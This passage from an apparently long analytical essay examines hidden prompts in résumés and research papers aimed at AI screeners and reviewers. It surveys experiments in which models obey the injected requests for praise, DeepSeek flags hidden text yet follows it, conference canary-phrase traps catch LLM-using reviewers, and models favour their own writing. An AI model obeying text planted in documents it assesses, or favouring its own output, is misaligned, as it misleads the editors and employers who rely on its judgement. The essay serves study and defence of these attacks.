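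The same survey found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. This fits a rate of 1% much better, because at that rate a manager who checks 25 résumés has a 22% chance of finding at least one with hidden text.

All these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Greenhouse sells hiring software, and in its press release it recommends identity checks and better "hiring signals" to remedy the distrust described in the survey. ManpowerGroup benefits from a reputation for catching tricks. HireEZ supplied the résumés for the academic study and has built both detectors into its products. But Zhang and colleagues published their error checks in enough detail for a reader to correct the headline figure, while the other companies gave no error checks with their estimates.

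### Why applicants do it

Applicants who talk about hidden text often say they only want a person to read their application. Tom Oliver, 23, who hid the instruction to ChatGPT that a British recruiter discovered, told the New York Times, "You just need that first chance." Fame Razak, the London consultant who got five interview invitations, argued that if agencies could use AI to screen CVs, he could use it too.

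Many applicants are also worn out. Rumage describes a Reddit user who tried hidden prompts after three months without hearing back from recruiters. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist, told Dodds that candidates "will try anything to just get an interview" once they have sent more than 100 applications. Dodds also found Reddit users who said software had wrongly rejected them and someone at the company had later admitted the mistake. Other users were angry at employers who screen with AI but forbid candidates to write with it.

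Recruiters' answers in the Greenhouse survey give these complaints some support. Only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritised. But the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds that arbitrary rejection by AI is mostly a myth and that the real problem is too many applicants for too few jobs.

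AI has added to the number of applications. Paoli reports that applications through LinkedIn rose more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, describes an "AI doom loop" in which candidates use AI to apply for more jobs, employers use AI to filter them out, and candidates respond by applying for still more. Applicants who expect no one to read their applications have little reason to worry about what a reader would think.

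### How recruiters react

Some recruiters treat hidden text as dishonesty and reject the applicant at once. The Korean newspaper article *흰 바탕에 흰 글씨” 이력서에 아예 ‘AI 비밀 메시지’ 넣어…채용담당자들 ‘발칵’* (김, 2026) relays two cases from Business Insider. In one, Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in one of several hundred résumés. The application was for a legal and compliance job, where Lee thought integrity particularly important, and he compared the trick to jumping a queue.

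In the other case, Simone Rini, co-founder of the Zurich flight-search company Zerolook, used an AI tool to check a fifth of about 350 résumés for two engineering jobs and found one with a hidden prompt. The prompt told the AI to put the application first and said the candidate's livelihood depended on it. The candidate had relevant experience, but Rini blocked them from applying again. Peditto told Dodds that an applicant whose résumé was already good enough has probably lost an interview by using the trick.

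Others are more relaxed. Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found Oliver's instruction, phoned to ask about it and described the conversation as "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Leaming won't call the practice malicious and sees catching it as part of the job. According to People Matters, Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, wasn't surprised by it, since applicants see hiring as a "black box".

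MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) introduces a column in which the recruiter Deepali Vyas blames employers, arguing that hiring systems reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the job. This complaint about the software is fair, but it doesn't help honest applicants, who face the same software and may lose their place to someone who hid text.

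It is not known which of these reactions is typical, or how often hidden text gets someone an interview before anyone notices it. The hireEZ résumés came without hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test hidden text on live screening systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants. Even with interview data, simply comparing applicants who hid text with those who didn't could be misleading, since those who hide text may be weaker candidates to begin with.

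## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

An author who hides an instruction in a research paper is usually gambling that a reviewer will give the paper to an LLM, which is often against the rules. Job applicants who do the same with a résumé can be fairly sure that software will read it.

### How a paper reaches an LLM

Journals and conferences send each submitted paper to a few researchers in the field, who recommend whether to publish it. A reviewer short of time can upload the PDF to a chatbot, ask for a review and submit the answer. The chatbot will probably receive all the text stored in the file, including any words the reviewer can't see.

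Many publishers forbid reviewers from using AI, partly because unpublished papers are confidential. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals, of which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. In July 2025 Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, were AI-assisted. Those reviews often recommended higher scores than human ones. The newsletter Scalene reports that an AI detector found some AI-generated text in nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science*. Both figures may include reviewers who only had an LLM polish their English,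 which would not expose the LLM to instructions hidden in the paper.

A rough calculation shows what an author's chances might be. If 15.8% of reviews are AI-assisted and a paper gets four reviews, the probability that at least one is AI-assisted is

1 − (1 − 0.158)⁴ ≈ 0.50.

The chance that a reviewer gives an LLM the whole paper must be lower than that.

Official AI reviewing removes this uncertainty. The AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference were the largest use of AI reviewing to date, according to King and Worthington. An author whose paper went to full review there could count on an LLM reading it. But organisers who run the model themselves can choose its instructions and remove hidden text beforehand, precautions that a reviewer secretly using a chatbot is unlikely to take.

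### The preprints of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* became the first to report hidden instructions to AI tools in research papers. It had found them in 17 preprints from 14 institutions, according to *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026). All 17 were on arXiv, the largest preprint server. A week later, Lin searched arXiv for phrases typical of these instructions, found 18 papers that contained them and sorted the instructions into four types.

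| Type | Papers | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Only a positive review, in two cases with no negatives |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper for its contributions, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Praise for four listed strengths, and only small, easily fixed weaknesses |

Seven of the papers contained the same instruction, word for word. Unless the same people wrote them all, authors probably copied it from one another or from a common source, much as candidates for the Pearson test copy templates. The detailed outlines took more thought. A review that mentions a few minor weaknesses looks more normal than one that mentions none, so an editor would be less likely to question it.

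Eighteen papers is a tiny number for a server that receives thousands a month, but it is a minimum, because Lin's search could find only instructions that used the expected phrases and were still in the public version of the paper. The same search found nothing on four other preprint servers, and Lin found no examples in published articles. Lin suggested that the trick was either still new or depended on the knowledge and habits of computer scientists.

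One author called the practice "inappropriate" and planned to withdraw the paper, while others defended what they had done. A university promised to draw up guidelines on AI.

### Two cases from November 2026

By November 2026, hidden instructions had turned up in a published article and in a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found none.

The article appeared in October in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Its five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. According to Jones, the text contained instructions for an AI reader to write a positive review immediately and "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, raised concerns about the article on LinkedIn, and the publisher investigated. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted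 by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Taylor & Francis had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies.

The authors confirmed that they had hidden the prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). Authors usually revise a paper after reviewers have criticised it, so these authors may have written the prompt for a second round of reviews. Arsel told Jones that everyone involved was at fault because reviewers don't read the papers, authors game the system, and publishers leave steps such as the final copyediting to machines.

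Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an SSRN preprint with a hidden instruction asking for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found the preprint when he searched Google Scholar for hidden prompts out of curiosity. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction. If other authors also delete their instructions before publication, searches of published articles will miss them.

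It is not known whether either prompt worked. Both papers reached a journal, but nobody has shown that a reviewer gave either one to an LLM or that the reviews would have been different without the prompt.

### Would a trap ask for praise?

One defence of the 2025 prompts, which Lin quotes from *Nikkei Asia*, was that they were a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". This has some appeal because authors may reasonably feel cheated if a reviewer pastes their work into a chatbot against the conference's rules. A hidden instruction also won't affect a reviewer who reads the paper properly.

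Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the LLM to review a different paper. For the same reason, teachers who hide instructions in assignments ask for an absurd word in the response. All 18 hidden prompts in the papers instead asked for praise or acceptance.

An author who receives a glowing review also can't tell whether an LLM obeyed the prompt or the reviewer liked the paper. An author who suspected an LLM would have to give up a favourable review to report it. The three detailed outlines are the most likely to be recognisable, since a review with the same four strengths in the same order might look suspicious. But reviewers routinely mention the listed strengths, such as novelty and technical depth, and the outlines also included an instruction to argue for acceptance.

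An author who hides a prompt in a paper may get a better review if nobody notices it, and can say it was a test if somebody does. Lin calls this defence "Schrödinger's misconduct".

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) notes that some people have called the prompts self-defence. An author who objects to being judged by an LLM could instead hide an instruction that stops the LLM from reviewing the paper. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues propose to study such "defensive" prompts. These would at least not give the author an advantage over others, whereas a hidden request for praise does, and it may deprive someone else of a place at a conference that accepts a limited number of papers.

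### Do the models obey?

Researchers test hidden instructions by having an LLM review the same paper with and without them. They need the comparison because some LLMs recommend accepting almost every paper anyway. Keuper analysed about 1,000 LLM reviews of ICLR 2024 papers and found that very simple hidden prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting over 95% of papers without a hidden prompt.

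*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test of a prompt taken from the arXiv preprints. The researchers added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. Both papers already averaged 8 or higher without the prompt, which left little room for an increase.

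Two larger studies, both of which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got very different results. Bonifazi and colleagues hid several sentences urging acceptance on every page of 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) used four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and repeated each test 30 times. They hid text describing the article as excellent and recommending acceptance.

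| Model | 200 ICLR papers (score out of 10) | One urology paper (score out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.54 → 5.86 | 3.14 → 4.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.48 → 4.49 | 2.50 → 5.00 |

In the urology study, the share of reviews recommending acceptance also rose from 0% to nearly 100%. In the study of 400 papers, Gemini 1.5 Flash raised its average score by 0.40 to 0.45 points. However, GPT-4o mini gave one paper a 1 because it detected the hidden text, so hiding a prompt carries some risk even if no human sees it.

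How the researchers prompted the models may explain part of the difference. Bonifazi and colleagues told them to review rigorously and keep to the conference's usual acceptance rate, while the scores from Choi and colleagues in the table come from a neutral prompt. However, Choi and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, and Gemini's score then rose even more, by 2.98 points. The wording of the hidden text and the type of paper also differed. The 30 repetitions make the urology result precise, but only for one paper, so the study of 400 papers is a better guide to the average effect on the models it tested.

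A reviewer's instruction to be harsh can outweigh the author's hidden prompt. When Bonifazi and colleagues asked the models to recommend rejection, the hidden text had no statistically significant effect on either version of Gemini, though it still raised GPT-4o mini's average score by 0.35 to 0.51 points. Lin also found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user asked for a negative review.

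### Warning the model

A reviewer could also warn the LLM that the paper may contain instructions. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, using 180 medical papers and four models: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model reviewed the original version of each paper, then a version with a hidden instruction to reach the opposite verdict. It then reviewed the altered version again, this time with a request to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

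The models reversed their verdicts in 84.4% of cases without the warning and 76.8% with it. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning a model does not meaningfully reduce its susceptibility. But the models had accepted most of the papers at first, so nearly 90% of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which authors would never request for their own papers. Analyzing the instructions to accept separately from the instructions to reject gives a different result.

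| Hidden instruction | Reversed without a warning | Reversed with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a paper the model had accepted | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |
| Accept a paper the model had rejected | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

For the kind of instruction that authors actually use, the warning cut the success rate almost in half. Claude's reversals fell from 15 in 32 cases to three. However, there were only 77 such cases, and the hidden instruction's true effect may be smaller than measured. DeepSeek, which accepted 98% of papers, might well accept one of its few rejects on a second reading even without the hidden instruction. The study didn't include a second review without hidden text to measure how often that happens.

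A model can also flag a hidden instruction and still follow it. After the warning, DeepSeek pointed out the hidden text in 61% of the papers but reversed its verdict in 99%. Flagging the text could help a reviewer who reads the whole answer, but it won't help one who copies only the verdict.

### Differences between developers

In the largest of these experiments, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, each with and without a short hidden instruction to be positive. The table covers papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. It shows how many got a higher score with the instruction and how many reached 8, which the researchers treat as good enough for acceptance. The results are for eight of the models and combine the three conferences.

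| Model | Version from | Score rose | Reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 45% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 77% | 66% |

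OpenAI's models became much harder to influence between April and August 2025, while Google's didn't improve at all in almost a year. So newer models aren't always more resistant, and resistance presumably depends on what each developer trains for. The Google models tested are all smaller, cheaper ones, but so are GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, which resisted well.

An author can't know which model a reviewer will use. For a paper that all these models would otherwise score below 8, the same hidden sentence would have had about a two in three chance of raising the score to 8 with Gemini 3 Flash, but about a one in 50 chance with GPT-5.4.

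The low figures may partly reflect chance. Adding any sentence to a paper could change an LLM's score slightly, and Li and colleagues did not test a harmless sentence for comparison. The instruction might therefore have caused few of the score increases in the 10% for GPT-5.4. The same problem affects their finding that hidden instructions softened the written criticism. Claude Haiku's reviews contained fewer negative expressions in 39% of cases, but random variation between reviews would alone lower the number in nearly half of cases.

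Results also varied between conferences for reasons that aren't clear. With GPT-4o mini, scores rose for 92% of the low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025, although the model used the same rating scale for both. The instruction made little difference with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, because it gave at least 93% of the papers from each conference an 8 or more even without the instruction.

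None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. They also used only one or a few fixed instructions, and Li and colleagues found that wording had a larger effect than anything else they varied. A model that resists a crude order to ignore its instructions might still follow a better-disguised one.

### ICML hides its own instructions

The best evidence about real reviewers comes from ICML 2026, which set a trap of its own. One of the conference's two LLM policies banned reviewers from using LLMs, and the other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

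*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, using a method based on the work of Rao and colleagues. Unlike the prompts that authors hide in their own papers, this instruction meets Lin's test for a genuine trap, because the phrases identify an LLM's review without making it more favourable.

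The random choice protects innocent reviewers. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose that a human reviewer happens to use ten phrases from the list. Those ten make 45 pairs, so the chance that they include the pair chosen for that paper is

45 / 14,400,000,000 ≈ 3 in a billion.

ICML estimated the chance of even one false match among the reviews under the ban at one in 10,000. If the ban had covered all of the roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance would have been about one in 4,000. A person also checked each match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

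The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These were linked to 398 of the flagged reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. Some published accounts link the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, because Agarwal and colleagues originally did so. They corrected this on 26 March 2026, explaining that the other 108 reviewers were not reviewing in connection with a current submission.

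The trap probably missed other reviewers who broke the rule, because it could catch only those who gave the LLM the whole file and kept both phrases in the review. It was also publicly known for most of the review period, so a careful reviewer could avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues write that it may have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses".

The result confirms that authors who hide prompts can influence reviews. In 795 cases, text invisible on the page affected a submitted review. An author's instruction could have reached the LLM in the same way, though it might not have worked as often. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models included the requested phrases over 80% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku seldom raised a score when hidden text asked for praise. Models may be more likely to follow a harmless request about wording than one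 to change their verdict. Lin quotes a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, but the figure comes from Rao and colleagues' work on detecting LLM reviews, so it is weak evidence of how often hidden instructions produce praise.

ICML's organisers reserved hidden instructions for their own use. The conference's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors from inserting text to manipulate LLMs. If one paper breaks the rule, the conference may reject every submission by the same authors, even if some of them didn't know about the text. This gives co-authors a strong reason to check the final file, but it could punish a researcher for something a colleague added just before the deadline. Li and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 also classed hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. New guidelines in South Korea ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

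### NeurIPS and the question of trust

NeurIPS 2026 set a similar trap. It allowed reviewers to use chatbots for background research but not to upload the papers to them, and it hid instructions in the papers telling LLMs to produce telltale phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the reaction.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects and "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He converts some PDFs to Word before reviewing them, and the conversion revealed the hidden text. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the first paper, then reversed the decision when he found hidden text in a second. He suspects other reviewers made the same mistake without correcting it. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who asked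 about the text not to penalise the papers.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and in NeurIPS's version of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. NeurIPS reportedly asked for phrases including "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unaided, so treating that phrase alone as proof would lead it to accuse innocent reviewers. The organisers won't explain their method because that would make it less effective. Outsiders therefore can't calculate its error rate, as they can for ICML.

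Nihar Shah, who led the ICML scheme and co-wrote the paper it was based on, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from an LLM. Trust also matters to authors whose confidential work ends up in a chatbot. At ICML, the reviewers in question had accepted the ban in advance and the false match rate was tiny, so Auer's objection is weaker there. The confusion over who wrote the hidden text is harder to dismiss, because once organisers hide instructions too, a reviewer who finds one can no longer assume that the author is cheating. If the reviewer assumes it anyway, an honest author may suffer.

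### How good are AI reviews, and of which papers?

Journals could try to keep LLMs out of peer review altogether, but they might lose better reviews. King and Worthington collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each human review with the AI review of the same draft. According to *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (Jones, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

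The human reviews were a demanding standard, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey had rated theirs as high or very high in quality. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 preferred text that sounded like an LLM's. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing, and told Jones that his organisation would now have to change what it does.

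Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington note that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*. *AI as a peer reviewer* compared AI and human reviews of 40 papers at a cardiology journal. Two editors, who didn't know which reviews were which, preferred the AI on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each point in a review separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington used a newer model than these studies did, and AI results will probably keep improving.

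All this evidence comes from ordinary papers. Authors in King and Worthington's study had even less reason than most to manipulate the reviewer, since they wanted advice on a draft and the review couldn't get it accepted anywhere. Hiding a demand for praise would only have deprived them of useful criticism. If a journal used the same model to decide what to publish, some authors would have a reason to hide one. E-rater's agreement with human readers on sincere essays didn't show how it would score nonsense, and the quality of a model's reviews of sincere drafts likewise doesn't show how it would handle papers with hidden instructions.

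Evidence is mixed on whether AI reviews keep their quality under manipulation. In the urology study, which used small models from 2024 and early 2025, the hidden sentence raised the scores and also lowered the share of reviews that found every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. Finding a paper's weaknesses is one of the seven areas in which King and Worthington found AI reviews better than human ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, most of the models that resisted hidden instructions also gave fewer high scores to begin with, which suggests that stricter judgement and resistance may go together.

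A simple, direct test would be to repeat King and Worthington's comparison with two copies of each draft, one containing a hidden instruction, and see whether the editors still preferred the AI's reviews. Even a model that passed might be vulnerable to authors who rewrite their abstracts in words that LLMs favour, without hiding any instructions.

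## Visible wording that AI assessors favour

Authors can influence an AI reviewer just by rewording the visible text of a paper, even if every statement in it stays true. Conferences that ban hidden instructions still allow authors to revise their own abstracts.

### Rewritten abstracts

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reworded abstracts on 100 papers: 40 rejected by ICLR, 40 AI-written papers rejected by Agents4Science (a conference for such work), and 20 from the journal *Nature Communications*. An LLM rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. Some rewrites had to keep the exact meaning, some were new abstracts based on a summary of the paper, and some presented its contribution more boldly. Software selected the versions that an AI reviewer rated highest. The AI then reviewed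 each paper eight times with each abstract.

Among the 80 rejected conference papers, the average rating rose for over 60% with the best of the three kinds of rewrite, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. In the significant cases, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. On ICLR's scale, one point separates a paper just below the acceptance threshold from one just above it. The process took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

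The 1.31 and 0.88 leave out the attempts that failed. If the other papers' ratings stayed the same, the average gain over all the papers was roughly

0.38 × 1.31 ≈ 0.5 points

with Gemini, and a third of a point with GPT. Some of the successes were probably luck as well. The significance test has a 5% false alarm rate, so three useless rewrites would produce at least one "success" for up to 14% of papers. The 38% is well above that. The 60% is much weaker evidence, because the best of three new sets of reviews will often beat the original set by chance.

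More than half of the attempts succeeded when the AI had initially rejected the paper. However, low ratings have more room to rise, and a paper that got unusually harsh reviews the first time will tend to do better the second time even if its abstract is unchanged.

In the main tests, the same model rewrote the abstract and reviewed the paper, so the author was in effect testing drafts on the eventual reviewer. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried the finished abstracts on other models and with other reviewing instructions. The success rate generally fell, but the gains in successful cases were about as large. Knowing which model will review the paper therefore helps an author but isn't necessary.

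Rewriting worked less well on the journal articles, which are longer. The most effective kind of rewrite produced a significant rise for four of the 20 articles with Gemini and for one with GPT, the number expected by chance alone.

### Reframing the whole paper

Yang and colleagues let their software revise the presentation of each whole paper, but not its experiments, figures, proofs or numerical results. The software made up to eight rounds of revisions, guided by the AI reviewer's comments. Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points across three models, and by at least one point for 75% of papers. This average includes failed attempts, unlike the 1.31 for rewritten abstracts.

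In one case, an AI reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer praised this as a strength. The paper's rating rose from 3 to 6, although its authors had done no new work.

Attempts to play down weaknesses made the reviewers' criticism harsher in 32% of rounds. Papers with real gaps in their experiments levelled off at scores of about 5.0 to 5.5, just short of acceptance.

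Rewording has a smaller effect when nobody tunes it to a particular reviewer. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs rewrite 120 ICLR submissions, changing one aspect of the style at a time, in either direction. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers. The table shows the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

| Aspect of the writing | More of it | Less of it |
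|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Complex language, which helped BABEL's nonsense get high scores from e-rater, made practically no difference to these reviewers. Cautious claims hurt papers more than assertive ones helped them, so a careful author could be at a disadvantage even if nobody else was trying to game the review.

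These are averages over reviewers that often disagreed, and some rewrites that helped with one model hurt with another. Asking the reviewer to be strict lowered ratings by 1.36 points, a larger effect than that of any single change in style. The researchers told the rewriting models to preserve the science, but the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and code, so some changes in meaning may have gone undetected.

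Changes in meaning are a clearer problem in Baumann, Pei and colleagues' *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Rewriting 60 ICLR papers once each with AI raised their ratings by an average of 0.45 points and made the papers more alike, but much of the added text interpreted the results in ways that the experiments didn't support. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Software that was free to invent evidence didn't significantly improve scores across the full set of papers, though it slightly improved those of rejected papers.

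### From a better review to an acceptance

Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead people to accept papers they would otherwise reject, but their study involved no human decision-makers, so it didn't test this. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

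Their statistical model of ICLR decisions gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose that one of a paper's four reviewers relies on an LLM, and a reworded abstract raises that reviewer's rating by 1.31 points. The paper's average rating rises by about 0.33. In the model, each extra point of average rating adds 3.327 to the logarithm of the odds of acceptance, so the odds are multiplied by

e^(3.327 × 0.33) ≈ 3.

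A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would then have a 75% chance.

This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend decisions, trust an inflated rating as much as any other. It also assumes that papers with higher ratings are accepted more often because of the ratings, and not partly because they are better papers. Area chairs may give less weight to reviews that show signs of LLM use, which agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for other reviews.

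Some area chairs use LLMs too. Among papers with the same ratings, those whose area chair's report showed signs of LLM use had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reports, it accepted only 19% of papers, whereas 47% were actually accepted, so the area chairs were evidently not just copying a model's verdict.

### Letters from a favoured model

Even applicants who don't try to game the assessment may gain or lose from their choice of AI writing tool. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) matched 50 real CVs to each of ten job adverts. They had 11 LLMs each write cover letters for the same candidates and told the models not to invent qualifications. Each candidate's applications for a job therefore differed only in which LLM wrote the letter. Nine of the LLMs then scored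 the applications from 1 to 10.

When the evaluators saw only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the same candidate's average, and those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 points below it. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, and letters by the most favoured writers then scored only 0.12 points above average. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker half on their CVs alone.

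A small advantage can still matter near a cut-off. The researchers simulated an employer that shortlists 25 of the 50 candidates for a job. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates all used Llama and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. An average of 1.8 strong candidates lost their places as a result, in addition to the two or so who lost out through ordinary score variation when everyone used the same model. Real applicants would use a mixture of tools, so the typical effect should be smaller.

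The evaluators consistently preferred letters that were close in meaning to the job advert and, to a lesser extent, letters that were easier to read. GPT-4o-mini's letters stayed closest to the adverts and did very well, but their advantage disappeared when the evaluators could see the CVs.

Pagan and colleagues call these preferences a bias independent of candidate quality. They are right about the candidates, but the letters may have differed in quality. One of the two laptop models wrote an average of 288 words when the instructions asked for 350 to 400, and a human recruiter might also prefer a fuller letter. No people judged the letters, so the study can't show whether the preferences were arbitrary or reasonable. The researchers also assigned the candidates to jobs they had never applied for.

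A model's preference for its own writing is harder to defend, because employers have no reason to want applicants who use the same software. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that LLMs preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by people, even after controlling for content quality. According to Pagan and colleagues, the models chose their own version 67 to 82% of the time, and candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The effect was much smaller in the cover-letter experiment and varied between models. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

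Models may prefer their own text partly because they recognise it. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that links this preference to the ability to recognise the text. They also cite an experiment in which labelling a text with a model's name shifted preferences by up to 50%, whether or not the label was true.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with research papers, with LLM reviewers scoring LLM-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. Two people then judged the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the biggest advantage. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the LLM-written one in 33%. Choosing these pairs exaggerates the disagreement between the LLM reviewers and the human judges, because the most extreme scores are the most likely to be mistakes.

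At real conferences, the preference largely disappears when reviews of the same paper are compared. Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who used LLMs rated LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but rated other papers only 0.25 points higher, a gap of 0.38 points. Among reviews of the same paper, the gap fell to 0.10 points and was not statistically significant. The larger gap seems to arise mainly because reviewers who used LLMs were lenient towards weak papers in general, which were more often LLM-assisted. These reviewers were people with AI help, however, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference in a system that lets the model decide.

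### Cheap tailoring on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs such as building a website, and human employers read a brief written application with each bid. The site therefore shows what happens to the value of well-tailored text when software can easily produce it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They had an LLM mark a large sample of these on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the advert, and four concerned general quality, such as grammar. The score was

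s = (18 / 28) × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks),

which runs from 0 to 18. An application that nearly copied another by the same worker got no tailoring marks.

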